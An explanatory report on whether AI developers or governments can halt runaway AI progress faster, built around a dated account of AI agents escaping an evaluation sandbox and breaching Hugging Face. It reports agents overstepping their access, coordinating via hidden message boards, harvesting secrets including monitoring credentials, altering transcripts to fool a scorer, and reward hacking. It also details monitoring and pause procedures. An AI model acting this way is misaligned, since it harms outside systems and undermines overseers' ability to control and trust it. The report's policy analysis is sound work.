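# Who can stop runaway AI progress faster: the developer or the government

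## Two ways to stop an AI developer, and why the time each takes matters

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Their engineers now use current models for part of the work of building the next ones. If that share kept growing, AI systems could eventually build better AI systems, which would then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The paper says that nobody has reached that point and that it is not inevitable.

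Runaway progress is the broader idea of capability growth that feeds on itself and outpaces human oversight. It does not require full autonomy, since people can stay formally in charge of research that they no longer follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that self-improvement, left unchecked, could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

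In a developer-initiated pause, or self-pause, a company stops its own training, testing or internal use without being legally required to. In a government-ordered halt, a state legally orders the company to stop, with penalties for disobeying. Both were used in 2026, when developers paused parts of their own work and the US government issued an order in June. Amodei's "pacing" differs from both because companies keep training models but take enough time over each to make it safe.

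### What there is to stop

A halt can interrupt work on a frontier model at any of several stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a vast amount of data. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, it attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. Developers also test the model with tools, such as a command line or a web connection, and a mistake in these tests can affect computers outside the company. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, including the researchers building its successor. Public release usually comes last.

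A developer can hold back pre-training, full internal deployment and general release separately, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes a further restriction, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can be used to help improve later ones.

A halt on public release alone would not directly stop self-improvement. When a new model finishes training, the company's researchers use it to write code and run experiments, which helps them build a stronger model, and then they repeat the process with that one. None of these steps requires customers, so a ban on release would affect self-improvement only slowly, through lost revenue.

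Anthropic is a recent example. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied the company's research from August to October 2026 and found a speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the public had never used the models behind it. Three of these models finished training between July and October. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes visible only when the data include the internal models. An authority that watched only releases would therefore have seen little change in pace.

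METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing them just before release does not manage the risk adequately. Anthropic's chief executive has since taken a similar position. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he outlined on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases.

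### Response time as a sum

Response time runs from the first dangerous event to the moment the work has actually stopped. It breaks down into five parts:

response time = noticing + deciding + obtaining authority + carrying out + confirming

The sum includes the time needed to confirm the stop because some jobs may keep running after the command. A company may run thousands of jobs at several sites, and nobody can be sure they have all stopped until someone has checked. The steps can also overlap, for instance when officials draft an order while still debating it, and the total time is then shorter than the sum.

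| Part | Self-pause | Government-ordered halt |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Staff can read their own logs and test results | Officials mostly wait for word from the company, a whistleblower or an outside evaluator |
| Deciding | A few executives can settle it, but their own revenue is at stake | Agencies must consult, but lose no sales |
| Obtaining authority | Almost nothing, since the company controls the work | Short if a statute already grants the power, very long if a legislature must first pass one |
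| Carrying out | Engineers end the jobs | Officials serve the order, then the same engineers end the same jobs |
| Confirming | Quick for the company, though outsiders have only its word | Slower, but the law can compel access |

The developer's head start is clearest in carrying out a stop. Unless a state can cut off the electricity or chips itself, its order requires the same engineering work as a voluntary pause, plus the time to serve the order. The state can save time on the decision instead. If an executive sees the danger but puts off the decision indefinitely, any order that arrives will stop development sooner.

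Obtaining authority is the step that varies most in length. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei contrasted the speed of AI with that of political institutions and wrote that legislation in particular "moves very slowly", a passage highlighted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But he was describing how long it takes to make law, and a state that has made its law in advance can skip most of that wait. A fair comparison has to specify whether the state already has the power it needs or must first create it.

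### How much can change during a delay

Whether a difference of days or weeks matters depends on how fast the models improve in the meantime. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every d days, and work continues at full speed during a delay of T days. The measure then grows by a factor of 2^(T/d).

| Delay T | Growth if d = 120 days | Growth if d = 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.01 | 1.06 |
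| 11 days | 1.07 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 1.41 | 32 |

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. With the slower doubling time, the measure grows by about two fifths during a halt that takes 60 days, which is unwelcome but leaves a broadly similar model. With the faster one, it doubles five times in the same period. For a given d, the difference between two routes depends only on the gap between their delays. The model is about 1.4 times as capable after 60 days as after one day when d is 120, and about 30 times as capable when d is 12. The developer's head start therefore matters little unless the doubling time is short.

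The 120 days are close to the recent pace on one measure, METR's "time horizon". This is the length of tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double about every seven months, and has doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 on. The 12 days are a hypothetical figure for progress ten times as fast. That is roughly comparable to the economic models in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, where automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

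Task length is an imperfect gauge of the speed of AI progress because the result depends heavily on the success rate one picks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Someone who cares about reliable work could conclude that models had barely improved.

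The newest models are also too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that even its expanded set of tasks is nearly saturated, and the post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about fourteen months of progress at one doubling every 120 days. Understanding AI concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or might be a statistical artefact. It adds that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much human work is none of these. A doubling of task length also does not mean a doubling of danger, because a small gain could be enough to let a model break out of a test environment, while a large one could make it better only at tidying code.

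The formula treats growth as smooth and the doubling time, d, as fixed. Real models arrive in steps. The three unreleased Anthropic models finished training roughly a month or two apart, so stopping a day late will usually make no difference but will occasionally let another generation finish training. A fixed d also leaves out the shrinking doubling times that make progress run away. If the first doubling took 120 days and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would occur before day 240. No physical process could follow that curve to its end, because chips, electricity or data would run short, but the example shows why a response time that is adequate today may not stay adequate.

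### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Code is only part of research, and more lines can simply mean longer programs. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and noted that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

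Estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's overall progress are lower than estimates for a researcher's output. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had markedly sped up research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was more hedged, and that METR worked out from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In September, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's own part in the work. OpenAI has published less. The Indian Express cites a claim of "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a measurement.

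The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen key employees. Most of those who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Scores on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

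The factor of two in press reports that progress is "twice as fast with AI's help" compares 2026 with an earlier period, not a laboratory using AI with one that doesn't. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the change. How much of it AI caused is less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as around 80%, with a wide margin. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. People were still directing the research, mostly with AI as an assistant.

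The index could overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But growth on the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended.

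Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He also agreed with many of the findings, which makes them somewhat more credible, since a company publicly calling for a slowdown gains little from admitting that it has sped up.

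The gap between Anthropic's public and private August reports is more directly relevant to response time. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that relied on the public text would have learned of this possible crossing in November, nearly four months late.

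If a twofold speed-up carried over to task length, the doubling time would fall from 120 days to 60. Task length would then double during a halt that took 60 days to carry out, instead of growing by two fifths. That is still far from the 12-day case, and estimates differ on whether progress will ever get that fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further gains within twelve months but had little confidence in that finding. thezvi reads a naive extrapolation as putting full self-improvement less than a year away. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself.

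## Who notices the danger first, and how long it takes

A developer can stop its own work quickly only if it notices that something has gone wrong. It should have an advantage in noticing, since the models run on its machines and it keeps the records. The incidents of 2026 test that expectation. In the most serious one, OpenAI and the company its models attacked both published dated accounts, so readers can calculate the delays on each side.

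### What a developer sees and what a state sees

During training, a developer can track the rewards a model earns, the tests it passes and how its behaviour changes from one version to the next. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, the developer can also log each action. Many models write out their reasoning as they go, called a chain of thought, and a second model can scan it for signs of cheating or sabotage.

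Very little of this leaves the company. No customer could have complained about the model behind most of the July attack, because it was a research prototype. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that only a few of its staff used the prototype and that the company never intended to release it.

A state relies mostly on company reports, whistleblowers, complaints from victims and its intelligence services, though it can also test models itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute had examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the attack, and OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding that such models were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. A government can learn from such a test what a model could do, but it still has no way of knowing what the model is doing on a company's servers at a given moment.

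In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to widen as developers use their strongest models internally first, possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

### The Hugging Face incident, by date

In July 2026, agents built on the two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

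Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The middle column counts days from 11 July, when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date (2026) | Days from first breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | −82 | Agents write a file to an internal OpenAI server, the first known case |
| 12 May | −60 | An agent leaves a note for other agents there, and a message board grows from it |
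| 26 May | −46 | Agents use the server to reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | −14 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | −6 | After an outage and a further alert, staff find that agents have taken over the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | −4 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
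| 8 July | −3 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | 0 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | +2 | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders |
| 16 July | +5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | +6 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 19 July | +8 | Another alert at OpenAI, over unusual use of credentials; staff begin to stop the test |
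| 20 July | +9 | OpenAI connects its own models to the attack |
| 21 July | +10 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face's own reconstruction starts earlier, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. It ends at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Counting from 9 July would add two days to every delay after the breach.

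### Why the early signs did not stop the test

OpenAI had evidence of trouble more than six weeks before the breach. The internal team that saw agents using the message board in late May also saw them reach the internet without permission. Staff traced the alert of 27 June to ExploitGym agents that were using the board and moving through the network, but let the test continue.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the failure to information not reaching the people with the power to act on it. Someone in the company had seen the most important sign, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

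Having the logs gave OpenAI an advantage only where a person or program was reading them. The company was already using its best tool, chain-of-thought monitoring, but mainly where staff used models for coding and less in research work like this test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the monitoring was inadequate and never alerted the researchers running the evaluation.

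The stop of 5 July is harder to judge because staff responded quickly. In a day, they opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. At 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had responded to the problem it had identified, a security hole in a piece of software, but it had not yet understood that agents were cooperating across separate tests and would look for another hole.

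These signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, but OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Outsiders have not been able to check how reasonable the decisions were. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. They studied nothing from before 26 June, so they did not cover the signs from May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the same outlet that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

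### The victim stopped the intrusion first

Hugging Face had far less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was driving the attack. But its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the compromise, and its staff ended it. About 58 hours passed between the first extraction of data on 11 July and the agents' last recorded action. The OpenAI alert that finally led to the discovery came almost six days after that.

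noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes a failure by Hugging Face, the victim, similar to OpenAI's. Several layers of security produced signals, but nobody raised their priority in time or connected them during the attack. Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

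Hugging Face still noticed first, probably because the same activity was easier to recognise from its side. OpenAI was running a hacking test, so unusual behaviour by the agents could easily be explained as part of the test, whereas nobody had a legitimate reason to hack Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI found out about its own role partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems, which had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Without that alert, the company might have taken even longer to find out. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name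 of an OpenAI server. When the two companies talked, they worked out that they had been investigating different parts of the same event.

Once OpenAI took the alert of 19 July seriously, it acted faster than any government could. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 the same day. Even so, the agents could do a lot in those five and a half hours. They had begun reading 956 stored secrets within two hours and forty minutes of the alert. A week earlier, they had gone from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

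OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also expects staff to pause suspicious work that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. If that is right, the developer's advantage could be as large as the theory suggests. But OpenAI refined its monitoring using hindsight from this investigation, so detecting this breach in the logs is weak evidence that it would detect the next incident, which may look different.

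Agents may also interfere with the records. METR and Redwood found that agents had altered transcripts of their own actions to convince the test's automatic scorer that they had solved the tasks properly. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. These facts don't show that agents set out to blind the staff watching them, but they suggest that a developer should not assume its internal logs will always show what agents did, and that a victim's separate records are useful.

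### Delays in other incidents

In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic described a similar experience with a simpler cause. Four models had reached real computer systems during safety tests because a testing partner had left the internet connection on when the instructions required it to be off. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The newspaper's description of these incidents as previously undisclosed is doubtful, because Anthropic had announced breaches of three organisations on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's report at the time, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, traced the tests involved back to April. Going by those dates, about three months passed between the earliest event and public notice. Even the longest session would have ended by itself long before then, so discovery that late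 can prevent a repeat but can't stop a session in progress.

The public learned of another OpenAI case still more slowly, around four months after it happened. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that tied the company to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The delay does not show when OpenAI itself found out. On 26 May, agents had also used other people's exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. OpenAI's dated account appeared 92 days later.

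Anthropic and Meta both disclosed their cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that one company's public embarrassment prompted others to search their records. The known delays are probably shorter than the typical delay, because any average leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws are meant to narrow this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In its findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wrote that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge.

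The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A separate rule sets a limit of 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Brookings. The report can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also file reports, according to Sidley, another law firm, so a victim such as Hugging Face can alert the state without going through the developer.

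The definition of what a company must report matters more than the 15-day limit. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

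The Hugging Face attack arguably fails that last condition, since it injured nobody and cost little. It may also fail the deception condition, because deception is hard to establish without the details that a report is supposed to supply. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

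New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act has since 2 August 2025 required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The AI Act gives no deadline in days for such models, but a voluntary code of practice sets one of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European duty applies to providers that place models on the EU market, so it is unclear whether it covers a prototype that never left the laboratory.

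The table shows the date by which each rule would have required a report if it had covered the Hugging Face attack and the time limit had started when OpenAI recognised its role.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest report, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 21 July |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
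| SB 53, other incidents | 15 days | 4 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "without undue delay" | No fixed date |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so its voluntary disclosure was at least as fast as the strictest of these deadlines. A company that preferred to keep quiet could have used the whole period. A reporting deadline therefore adds to the state's response time in a simple way:

time until the state knows = time until the company discovers the incident + time it takes to report

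Under SB 53's ordinary rule, this comes to 9 + 15 = 24 days from the first breach. In that time, capability would grow by about 15% if it doubled every 120 days, or quadruple if it doubled every 12 days. The 24 days don't include any time for officials to read the report, ask questions or draft an order.

The date a report is due also depends on what counts as discovery. If the clock had started with the alert of 27 June, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the breach. California's 15-day rule would have required one by 12 July, while the breach was under way. But OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the alert justified stopping a test, so they are unlikely to have thought it worth reporting to a state. A shorter deadline does not reduce the time a company takes to recognise the danger, which can be weeks.

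Officials can also learn of a risk without any incident. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The emergency office could learn from these summaries that a laboratory is running something dangerous, though a quarterly summary can be out of date by the time it arrives.

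Little of what the office learns reaches the public. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, that companies can have trade secrets blacked out even in lawmakers' copies, and that the state's first summary is not due until 2027. An absence of reports is also hard to interpret, because companies may not be complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the state assembly, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was.

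Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's view of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, whether or not anyone has been hurt. For urgent cases, they suggest a brief notice first and details later. They also think companies could report many incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, more slowly so that engineers can concentrate on containing the problem. That delay is sensible if the purpose of reporting is to learn from accidents, but not if it is to let a state stop one in progress.

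OpenAI itself came to want a stronger law and publicly asked for one about a month after the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he made the claim.

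### How large the head start was

OpenAI's lead over the public depends on what counts as noticing. OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet without permission around 26 May, about 56 days before the company told the public about the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. But OpenAI didn't know that its models had carried out the attack until 20 July, so it understood the evidence only one day before the public did.

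Outsiders were the first to know that an attack had taken place. Hugging Face had announced it and reported it to law enforcement by 16 July. It is unclear whether or when the FBI heard, as Forlini (2026) noted at the time in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Some part of the state may therefore have known of the attack four days before the company responsible knew that it was responsible.

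That would not have been enough for a government to order a halt, because nobody could yet say whom to order. Hugging Face's evidence pointed to an autonomous agent whose maker was unknown. No official could have sent OpenAI an order over this attack before 20 July, and an order that day would have been possible only if the company had called at once. OpenAI had begun shutting down the test on the evening of 19 July.

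The first notice also left out information an official would have needed. On 21 July OpenAI described models trying to obtain the answers to a test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had already found a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena that week. Members of Congress had also demanded records, with little success.

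The developer was therefore still the first to stop its own agents, but by a day or so at most, and six days after their victim had shut them out. An independent evaluator inside the company might have given the state some of the 56 days, but only if the evaluator had recognised in May what OpenAI's own staff missed.

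## How a developer stops its own training and internal work

OpenAI's staff began ending test runs on 19 July 2026, within six hours of the alert that led them to the Hugging Face attack. The company did not restart its largest training run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller ones. A developer can stop the activity that caused alarm within hours, but making all of its research safe to run again can take weeks.

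### From an alert to a stopped run

An AI agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run, a separate program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes its next action. Engineers can break the loop by switching off inference (running the model to produce output) or by blocking the program that carries out the actions. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, many copies of the model go through the loop at once, and other machines adjust the model according to the rewards the copies earn.

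A pause starts when a monitoring program or an employee raises an alert. Someone then needs the authority to act on it. An on-call engineer can end a single test, because a mistaken stop wastes little work, but may hesitate to halt the company's most expensive run without approval from a manager, who may be asleep. Companies can avoid this delay by deciding in advance who may stop each kind of work.

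If agents may already have reached systems they should not touch, staff need to cut off the agents' tools and network access before starting an orderly shutdown. Otherwise the agents can keep acting while the machines save their work. Staff also have to cancel any passwords or keys the agents have collected, since these would still work from other computers after the run ended.

Even then, a stop does not undo what agents have already done. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, during a test. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. Ending the test run during that hour would not have taken the package offline.

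Engineers also want to be able to resume the run later. For this they need a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and everything else needed to resume training. Training software normally saves checkpoints at regular intervals, so an abrupt stop loses half an interval's work on average.

Resuming from the latest checkpoint is not always safe, because it contains whatever the model had learned by then. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing its task, in an RL run for a model called Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to game a reward for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff went back to a checkpoint from before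 the model had picked up these habits and changed the tasks that had taught them. They lost three days of training, an amount that depended almost entirely on how long the problem had gone unnoticed rather than on how long the machines stood idle.

Ending the jobs is mostly routine, since engineers do it whenever hardware fails or an experiment goes badly. But large runs often restart by themselves after a fault, so engineers also have to switch off the automatic restart.

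### Why stopping everything takes longer

To stop only the dangerous part of its work, a large developer's staff must first find out what is running, what each job can access and which jobs depend on one another. Each run has an owner, an entry in the scheduling software and a known set of machines, but the developer has many runs on several clusters (groups of linked computers), and outside partners test its models in their own environments.

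A blanket rule is quicker because nobody has to identify the dangerous run, but it also halts a great deal of harmless research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the July attack the company stopped inference with its frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed its workloads (jobs, or sets of related jobs) one at a time to decide which could resume.

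That review took weeks because many workloads needed changes before they could pass it. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) for any job that ran code written by a model. It changed its networks so that a break-in at one point would not give access to the internet, and it removed shared services that agents might exploit. About four weeks after the attack, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for these upgrades, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These workloads involved Astra, a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI upgraded the environments for safety and alignment research first, which suggests that the stop had interrupted some work meant to make the models behave better.

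Anthropic ran short of reviewers even without an emergency. By the spring of 2026 it was producing RL environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which a model trains, faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automatic review flagged. In April the company began a freeze of roughly a month on all changes to the environments in use, and it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of these environments for faults and reinstated them only after repair. The freeze gives a rough idea of how long a thorough review takes, although it applied to changes and not to training itself.

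Switching off all inference would also shut down some of the company's defences, because AI models now do much of the monitoring. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. After a complete stop, the company would have to check by other means that agents had left nothing running.

The developer then has to keep the work stopped. At the end of August, Anthropic was still building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than its new rules required. Without such controls, an internal ban depends on every employee remembering it.

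### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In the June and July incidents, OpenAI's staff let a test continue unless they had a reason to stop it. Under a rule the company described in August, staff instead need a reason to let work continue once the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert.

The monitoring starts with small detectors called activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

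OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The time to a pause is therefore:

time from dangerous act to pause = time until monitoring picks it up + up to 30 minutes + up to 30 minutes

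The hour covers only the last two terms. If the detectors missed a theft of data for a week, the pause would come a week and an hour late. An hour can also be too long, since Anthropic's PyPI package was online for only about that long. But the rule would have been a clear improvement in July. A pause 30 minutes after the 19 July alert would probably have come before agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets.

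OpenAI words its procedure cautiously, saying that it "aims" to issue the alert in time and "expects" its teams to pause, and that this is its current implementation. Accounts differ on whether the pause is automatic. Fortune (2026) reported that it is automatic if staff do not resolve the alert within 30 minutes, whereas OpenAI's own text leaves the pause to its teams. An automatic pause would be more dependable at night, when a tired engineer might ask for more time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors on customers' use of the model that automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity, and states that they resemble the company's internal monitors.

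The monitoring requirement covers all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of Astra with tools. It does not cover weaker models or work without tools, which includes pre-training. A pause under the rule applies only to the suspicious activity, so the laboratory's other work continues.

The larger gap for stopping runaway progress is that the rule applies when a model misbehaves, not when progress is too fast. A model that followed instructions and helped researchers build a much stronger successor in a few weeks would not break any security boundary, so it would not trigger an alert from the monitors.

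OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. The company's total compute would rise by less, for example by about 10% if the monitored inference made up half of it. The overhead is still substantial for RL, which needs a lot of inference because the model has to attempt every task.

People make the final decision, and they can misjudge. At Anthropic, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI asks for a conclusive answer, which makes it harder to dismiss a warning casually, but staff who see many false alarms may still come to expect the next warning to be false.

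The evidence investigators read may also be misleading. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, pointed to research showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. Accidents can undo such precautions, as when Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which it worries could teach a model to conceal its real reasoning.

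Anthropic has a classifier that can stop a task without waiting for a human decision. When it detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It responds almost immediately to behaviour it recognises, but it ends only that task. People still have to decide whether the problem is serious enough to halt the whole run.

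### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the pauses that the two companies reported between July and November. "Time to act" counts from when the company recognised the problem, which could be long after the dangerous event. The last column shows which timings have some outside support and which rely only on the company's word.

| Work that stopped | Trigger | Time to act | Length | Condition for restart | Evidence for the timing |
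|---|---|---|---|---|---|
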